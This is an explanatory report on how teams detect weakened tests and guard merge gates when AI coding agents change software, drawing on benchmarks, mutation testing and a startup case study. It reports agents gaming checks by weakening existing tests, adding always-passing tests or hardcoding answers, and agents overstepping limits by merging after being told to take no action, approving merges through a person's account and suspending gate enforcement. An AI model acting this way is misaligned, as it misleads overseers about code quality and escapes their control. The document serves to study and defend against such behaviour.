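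Benchmarks often combine new tests with old ones. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 large changes to established software systems, uses two kinds of test. A fail-to-pass test fails before the developers' own implementation is applied and passes afterwards. A pass-to-pass test passes both times, so it checks behaviour that should stay the same. Selecting tests this way leaves out any old test that fails because of the intended change, so nobody has to work out later which failures were expected. Tests for an ordinary pull request can't be selected this way because there is no finished implementation to run them against first.

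Hidden tests can also be harder than the visible ones. *SpecBench* (2026) gives agents 30 tasks, from a parser for a common data format to an operating system kernel. Its visible tests check each feature alone, and its hidden tests combine the same features as a user would. The gap between the two pass rates grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size.

*SpecBench* treats that gap as a measure of reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) argues that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't by itself evidence of reward hacking, and looks instead for answers written into the program to pass the visible tests. *Countdown-Code*'s narrower reading seems right, because larger programs also have more feature interactions where honest mistakes can occur. In EvilGenie, honest attempts also failed some held-out tests.

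### How often agents break existing behaviour

*TensorBench* (June 2026) measured this on 199 tasks, nearly all of them new features for a numerical library called Scorch. The library has 160 to 280 test functions, depending on the version. Most run an operation on random numbers and compare the result with a trusted implementation's.

| Model | Patches that broke an existing test | Judged runs that weakened an existing test | Judged runs with a new test that always passes |
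| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.1% | 0.5% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.6% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.1% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 28.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.7% | 1.8% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.2% | 1.4% | 25.5% |

The GPT models ran in OpenAI's Codex and the Claude models in Claude Code. All the runs took place in April 2026, and newer models have come out since.

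In 19 of GPT-5.5's failed runs, every test the agent added passed, but an existing test failed. Anyone who relied only on the agent's tests would have accepted those patches.

The benchmark applies all of the agent's changes, including those to test files, and doesn't restore the original tests, so an agent could hide a broken test by weakening it. To look for this, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 judged all 1,393 runs, with neither model deciding on its own runs. The percentages for weakened tests amount to about eight runs, which suggests restoring the originals would have raised the break rates by one or two percentage points at most. But the judges' overall verdicts agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.367), and the table leaves out 220 runs on which they disagreed.

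The task descriptions also told agents not to run the test suite, though nothing enforced this. An agent that never sees a test fail can't fix what it broke and has little reason to weaken the test. In ordinary work, where agents do run the tests, they would probably leave fewer tests broken and perhaps weaken more of them.

The much larger changes in *Lolbench* broke a lot more. For 27 of the 28 combinations of model and agent software, between 66% and 81% of the pass-to-pass tests, all of which had passed before the change, still passed afterwards. The other combination scored 43%, but it often ran out of time before submitting anything. A single change that doesn't build can fail every test in a project, so these shares of tests aren't comparable with the *TensorBench* figures, which are shares of patches.

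Tests from before an agent's first change don't check what it builds afterwards. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models worked through chains of requests on the same code. A language model classified 1,329 of the failures as regressions, meaning that the agent broke behaviour it hadn't been asked to change. In 1,251 of them, at least one older test that should have kept passing failed. The failing tests included hidden tests from an earlier request in 1,111 of those cases, and they all came from the original project in only 126. The agents were mostly breaking things they had built themselves, so a team that restores original tests needs the suite as it stood before the latest change, including good tests for the agent's earlier work.

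### How weak the reference tests can be

A program can pass every original and hidden test and still be wrong. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SWE-ABS* for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people have checked. They collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents, then used GPT-5 to strengthen the benchmark's tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the patches (19.78%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%.

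One task asked for a change to how Django passes a database password to another program. The password has to be text, so the correct patch converts it. The benchmark's test used only a password that was already text, and 25 patches without the conversion passed.

New tests can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found that 53 tasks (10.6%) had tests that required details of the known fix and could reject other correct solutions. They calculated the 19.78% after correcting those tests. Excluding all rejections on those 53 tasks leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2% of the total.

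The results of strengthening the tests also fit the earlier results on coverage. GPT-5's first tests rejected at least one patch on 190 tasks. Adding tests for code that hadn't run raised this to 198. Adding tests to reject plausible but wrong patches, a form of mutation testing, raised it to 251.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that the benchmark inflated agents' results by leaving out test files that the developers' pull request hadn't changed. It recommends running all the developers' tests that check how the program works, though some patches that pass them are still wrong.

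The mutants in *Lolbench* (September 2026) are complete but incorrect solutions produced by language models. For instance, a mutant might leave out a required feature or change a default value. The fail-to-pass tests that came with the developers' changes killed 1,031 of the 1,688 mutants (61.08%). With 754 added tests, the suite killed 1,620 (95.97%). But 622 of the added tests were written to kill mutants that had survived, so the higher figure doesn't show how well the suite would catch other faults.

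Peng and colleagues kept a mutant only if it passed all the old (pass-to-pass) tests, so those tests caught none of the 1,688 mutants. The mutants are therefore a poor measure of how strong the old tests were, but they are 1,688 wrong solutions that a team would accept if it ran only those tests.

### Restricting edits to tests

Preventing an agent from editing existing tests would stop edits A, B and C, which running the original tests can't detect. Telling the agent not to edit them is the weakest form of prevention, because the agent decides what counts as a violation. *The Verification Horizon* describes an agent that acknowledged a rule about modifying tests, then wrote a new file into the project's test folder, though the file may have been harmless.

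Making test files read-only prevents agents from editing them, but the experiment by Zhong and colleagues showed that agents can still cheat in the program itself. Test helpers, snapshots and the test runner's settings also have to be read-only.

Locking tests causes problems when a task requires different ones. If the shop wants to cut its fee to 4 and the agent can't edit T4, no correct program passes the suite. The agent can either stop and report the conflict or pass T4 by returning 5 for a total of exactly 49 and 4 for everything else. Locked tests can also go stale, as T4 does when the free-delivery threshold rises to 60, and the agent can't update them even if it notices.

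A project can instead let agents edit tests but require a person to approve the edits before they are merged. This allows the price cut to go through, but the approver still has to find out whether anyone asked for it. It could also require many approvals, since most of the agent-supported pull requests that Milanese and colleagues studied changed test code. Many of those only added tests, so a project could allow additions without approval and require it only when a static check finds that an existing test, or something it depends on, has changed.

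*sudo L7* leaves the tests editable and gives the grader both the test output and the agent's changes, so the grader can see whether the suite was rewritten. The grading criteria enter the agent's workspace only after its turn ends. A team could similarly let the agent work with any tests, then run the originals and show the approver the results next to the test diff. For edit D, the approver would see that the original T4 fails and would have to check the price. For edit C, they would see that the original T4 passes, so the agent would need some other reason for loosening it.

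## How reliable are the signals as conditions for merging?

A team can turn any of these signals into a merge gate, an automatic condition that a pull request must meet before anyone can merge it. Most of the studies so far measured tests after the agent had finished, and the agent wasn't working towards the measure. With a gate, the agent usually knows the condition and can keep revising its work until it passes.

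Atlassian requires pull requests to its Jira software to reach a set mutation score before developers can merge them, according to the company's article *Rovo Dev CLI and mutation testing to write better tests*. The company also has its coding agent write tests that kill surviving mutants, and its sample instructions tell the agent to stop once the score reaches 80%. The article reports good results but gives no figures on bugs caught.

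Researchers also use these measures to train models. *Ockhamareto* (2026), which presents a method for training models to write short test suites, lists two systems that reward a model for coverage. A third, *MIST-RL* (2026), rewards each test for killing mutants that earlier tests missed.

When agents work towards a signal, the tests can improve while the signal becomes less informative. Suppose a check flags nine of ten weakened suites when agents don't know about it. Once agents see the flags, they might restore the old tests in six of the nine suites and weaken the other three in a different way that the check misses. Four weakened suites then remain instead of ten, but all four pass the check, whereas only one did before.

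### What each number leaves out

A coverage threshold requires tests to run the code, but not to check what it does. Atlassian gives the example of a deliberately bad calculator test that adds 2 and 3, ignores the result and asserts that 5 equals 5. The test reaches 100% line coverage and would also pass a gate requiring at least one assertion, but it detects neither of the two mutants.

Tools that aim for passing tests and coverage have made similar mistakes on real projects. *MuMuTestUp* (Tian, Liu et al., 2026) describes two tests that REACCEPT, the tool for updating outdated tests, repaired badly. In one, the program now returned a different web address, and REACCEPT removed the comparison instead of correcting the expected address. In the other, a method had a new name, and REACCEPT deleted the line that called it, removing one of the test's six checks. Tian and colleagues chose these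 examples to promote a competing tool, so the examples don't show how often such mistakes happen.

*Bounded Loops* (2026) calls this kind of failure "hollowing": the work loses its content but still passes the gate, which checks only its structure. The paper reports 14 instances, all from a set of automated agent loops that its authors chose and for which they built the gates.

Assertion counts have the same weakness. *Testing with AI Agents* (2026) found that agents' tests contain more assertions for their length than tests written by people, but did not determine whether they catch more faults. Someone could meet a target by adding ten assertions like the one in edit C, which only rejects `None`. A target can also discourage good edits, because replacing three loose assertions with one exact comparison lowers the count.

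Mutation scores are harder to raise with empty tests, but tests that treat a fault as correct behavior can still raise them. A test can also kill a mutant without checking what the program does. Kammler and Sobania (2026) occasionally saw generated tests do this in *Testuary* and added a step to remove them. *GRPO with State Mutations* (2026) trains a model to plan tests for hardware designs. It rewards the model for detecting mutants only once basic functionality is right, with the stated aim of preventing reward hacking.

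Optimising a suite for its scores can also remove useful tests without any misbehaviour. Testuary, a tool that generates test suites, keeps the fastest set of tests that still covers the same lines and branches and kills the same mutants. With the shipping tests and mutants M1 to M6, that rule would delete T3, the only test that checks free delivery for members.

A fixed threshold can let weakened tests through. If a suite kills 900 of 1,000 mutants, it can lose 100 of those kills and still pass an 80% threshold. A gate that lists each lost kill would show all of these losses.

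### Better tests from the same feedback

An agent has specific gaps to fix when it knows which lines no test runs and which mutants survive. Several systems use such feedback to write or repair tests, including AdverTest (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Test vs Mutant*). All three systems below improved on earlier tools, but only AdverTest's main result comes from a measure that was not part of its feedback.

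| System | Its result | Best earlier tool | Was the result also the target? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuMuTestUp | 72.4% of mutants killed | 62.1% | Yes |
| Testuary | 98.6% of mutants killed | 68.2% | Yes |
| AdverTest | 66.6% of real bugs detected | 61.4% | No |

MuMuTestUp updates outdated Java tests. It gives a language model a list of the lines and branches the test misses and the mutants that survive, then runs the revised test and repeats, up to four times. Tian and colleagues tried it on 571 outdated tests from ten projects. The 16.66% improvement in mutation score reported in their abstract is relative; the gain with GPT-4.1 was about ten percentage points.

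Without the feedback on mutants, the mutation score fell from 72.4% to 65.9%, so the feedback helped the model kill mutants. But branch coverage rose from 63.4% to 66.9%. Tian and colleagues suggest that killing mutants and covering branches compete for the model's attention. They measured coverage, mutation scores and whether the tests compiled and passed, but didn't test the suites on real bugs.

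MuMuTestUp can't settle edit D either. When an assertion fails, the tool revises it to match the program's new behaviour, so it would presumably change T4 to expect 4 regardless of the task. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty program can cause the failure, and they rely on developers to notice this during review.

Testuary writes new Python test suites. It combines 25 separately generated suites, then has one agent improve coverage and another kill surviving mutants. On 45 source files, average line and branch coverage exceeded 99.9% after the coverage stage, but about 17% of mutants survived. The mutation stage then raised the mutation score by 15.4 percentage points.

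The same program, Cosmic Ray, supplied the surviving mutants and calculated the final score. This favours Testuary in the comparison, because CoverUp, the best of the earlier tools, is designed to increase coverage. Kammler and Sobania also didn't test the suites on real faults. A fairer test would show the agent only some of the mutants and calculate the score from the others, as benchmarks do with hidden tests.

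Chang and colleagues come closest to showing that the feedback improves protection. In their system, AdverTest, one language model writes tests while another writes mutants that those tests miss. On the main set of 200 real Java bugs, AdverTest's tests detected 66.6%. EvoSuite, an older tool that searches mainly for high coverage, covered the most lines but detected only 44.4% of the bugs.

They also tried different kinds of feedback with a weaker model on 50 of the bugs.

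| Feedback to the model writing the tests | Bugs detected |
| --- | --- |
| None (a single round) | 26% |
| Lines that no test runs | 34% |
| Some mutants survive, with no details | 40% |
| The surviving mutants themselves | 54% |

The gap between coverage feedback and full mutant feedback is ten bugs, so its size is uncertain, but it is consistent with the larger comparison. The results also depend on where the mutants are. AdverTest at first found 7 of 12 Python bugs, and found 11 after the researchers added mutants to lines that the tests ran but that had none.

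The tests came from the corrected version of each program, and the researchers used the faulty version only to check whether the tests would fail. This resembles protecting working code from later mistakes, so it doesn't show that an agent can find a bug it has just written.

These results support giving agents the feedback. They don't support merging whatever reaches the target.

### A merge gate in stages

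Before merging, a project can run quick checks for weakened tests on every change and slower ones only on the changes that need them. The time estimates below assume a project with a five-minute test suite and 1,000 mutants. The last estimate is a guess.

| Stage | What it passes to the next stage | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Record a baseline from the main branch | The old tests and settings, and the lines that each test runs | One run with per-test coverage after each merge |
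| 2. Compare tests, settings and coverage | Deleted, edited or missing tests, changed settings, and lines that tests no longer run | Seconds, plus the test run that the team needs anyway |
| 3. Run the original tests on the new program | Old tests that now fail, and deleted or edited tests whose old versions still pass | About five minutes |
| 4. Mutate the changed code and the lines that deleted or edited tests used to run | Mutants that only the old tests kill, and survivors in the changed code | Minutes to about four hours |
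| 5. Have a person review unexplained losses | A decision with a reason, which becomes part of the next baseline | Perhaps ten minutes per pull request |

In the pull request that adds an invoice function and deletes T2, stage 2 reports that T2 is gone although `shipping_fee` still exists. Stage 3 shows that T2 still passes, so the new code didn't require its deletion. Stage 4 finds that M3, which starts free delivery just above 50, now survives. The reviewer therefore knows to ask whether anything else still checks that an order of exactly 50 gets free delivery.

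For edit D, stages 2 and 3 report the changed expected value and the failure of the original T4. Stage 4 adds no information, so the reviewer has to look up what the task required.

If stages 2 and 3 find nothing, the team can skip the search for lost kills in that pull request. Mutants in the changed code can still reveal stale tests, but the team could run them overnight.

Stage 4 takes less computation if the team reuses earlier results. *Incremental mutation testing in the Bitcoin Core* (2026), a forum post, proposes skipping a file if neither the file nor the tests used to analyse it have changed. Checking the tests for changes matters because edits A, B and C change only tests. The post also proposes not generating mutants for lines that no test covers. If the gate applied this rule to coverage measured after edit A, it would skip M6, because deleting T1 leaves the `raise` line uncovered.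 The gate should therefore use the baseline's coverage to choose lines.

A merge gate can refer a change to a person instead of allowing or blocking it. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents' own workflows, does this when results are inconclusive or coverage is low. The same rule would suit weakened tests. Failing tests would block the merge, and a reviewer would check any unexplained deletion or any mutant that the tests used to kill but no longer do.

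*Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, gives a practitioner's account of using similar checks while agents rebuilt an internal web application and wrote all its tests. Coverage checks ran throughout the coding sessions and again in the automatic pipeline. Mutation testing used a lot of computing power, so the practitioner started those runs by hand.

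One file had 100% statement coverage and 13 surviving mutants. It had no unit tests of its own, and a large acceptance test ran its code without checking the results. The developer found the checks useful but warned that they could give a false sense of security, and still wanted a person involved. The article describes one developer's experience with one application and doesn't measure whether the checks prevented any bugs.

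### Keeping the gate out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit the baseline or the settings can change what the gate measures. Codeminer42's *How Far Can AI Self-Validate Rails Code?* describes a gate that records the current number of warnings from a code scanner and fails if that number rises. To accept a new warning, someone has to raise the recorded limit, and that edit appears in the diff.

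That only helps if a person has to approve the edit. In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, the agent was allowed to raise some limits slightly when it judged restructuring the code unnecessary. It often raised the code complexity limit, but suggested good improvements when the author pressed it. The author later noticed that this rule lacked the instruction to treat higher limits as an exception.

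However, instructions aren't a substitute for access controls. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines 786 pull requests merged at Bashi AI, the financial software startup where Manji is technical lead. Markers or other records linked 657 of them to agents. In one case, an agent merged two pull requests after being told to do research and take no action.

The company's gate required a passing test run and approval from an account other than the author's. From 3 October, all 263 merges into the main branch (not counting automatic dependency updates) met both conditions. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from an agent using Manji's account. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals by Manji, and the records don't show whether Manji or the agent decided to approve the merge.

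The shared account could also change the gate's rules. Before 3 October, agents had suspended enforcement for individual merges, mostly under a recorded emergency procedure. A merge script also wrongly recorded four merges as having passed their tests, because it read a summary status instead of the result of the required check.

Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from people and letting only people change the rules. GitHub supports part of this through a code-owners file, which lists the people who must approve changes to particular files. For a gate on weakened tests, those files should include the coverage exclusions, the test runner settings, the mutation settings and the gate's own scripts. The baseline should come from the main branch, through a process the agent's account can't modify.

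*Bounded Loops* recommends testing a gate on defects that the gate's author didn't write. A team could have someone else weaken a few tests and make a few legitimate edits, then see which changes the gate flags.

A limited search found no field trial that measured how many weakened tests such a gate catches in agents' pull requests, or how many legitimate changes it delays. Manji's study is the closest, but it examines approvals and test runs, not whether the tests were weakened. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examines how often developers merge agents' work despite failed checks. Dipongkor and colleagues present their coverage measurements as groundwork for quality gates but didn't try one.

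### How many flags are right?

Even a fairly accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if weakened tests are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pull requests degrade the test suite without justification. A check that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990 would produce 9 correct flags and about 50 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unjustified degradation (10) | 9 | 1 |
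| Everything else (990) | about 50 | about 940 |

Only 9 of about 59 flags are right, or 15%. In general, if a share p of pull requests degrade the tests, the check finds a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

share of flags that are right = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Finding all ten cases would raise the result only to 17%. Reducing the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%. The original check would also be right about half the time if 5% of pull requests were degraded instead of 1%. Nobody knows the real share, and it probably differs a lot between projects.

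A false alarm rate of 5% is plausible. Dhuri's simple screen for tampering flagged about 9% of agents' steps, although nobody has checked how many of those flags were correct.

A check whose flags are right 15% of the time shouldn't block merges automatically, because it would stop about five legitimate changes for every bad one. It could still help decide which pull requests people review. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 59 flagged pull requests would take about ten hours, or about an hour per real case found, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000. But if reviewers get used to false alarms and start approving flagged changes without reading them, they will miss the real cases.

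### Checks that miss the same faults

A second check can reduce false alarms or find more cases. How much it helps depends on whether the two checks make the same mistakes. The table below shows the results for the same 1,000 pull requests when both checks have the same error rates as before.

| Rule | Real cases flagged, of 10 | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
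| One check | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Both must flag it, independent errors | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |
| Either may flag it, independent errors | 9.9 | 97 | 9% |
| Either rule, identical errors | 9 | 50 | 15% |

If two checks make errors independently, a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. Requiring both to agree then removes most of the false alarms but also misses about one more real case. A fast check can therefore usefully pass its flags to a slower one. The second check adds nothing if it always makes the same mistakes as the first.

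Real checks are only partly independent. If a project removes a feature along with its tests, a static check reports the deleted tests, and a coverage check may report lines in shared code that no longer run. Both flags have the same innocent cause, so their agreement is weak evidence that the deletion was wrong.

Several signals can also miss the same edit for the same reason. A gate that combines project, diff and file coverage still misses edit C, because none of the three measures what the assertions check. Adding a mutation comparison can catch edit C but still misses edit D, because coverage and mutation testing both measure the tests against the new program, without checking whether that program is correct.

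The same problem arises when one model writes the program and its tests, then reviews both. If the model has misunderstood the task, the program, tests and review can be consistent with each other but wrong. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) argues that checking the tests with deliberate faults is especially important in this situation. This can show that the tests check too little, but not that the model has misunderstood the task.

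Adding a person doesn't necessarily make the review independent. An engineer at Bashi AI described having agents read the changes and draft reviews, then checking the agents' findings. Manji points out that someone who works this way may miss whatever the agents missed. The company's other engineer said reviews had mattered when the reviewer tested a change against something outside the diff, such as boundary values, and had added little when the reviewer only read the diff "like a model would".
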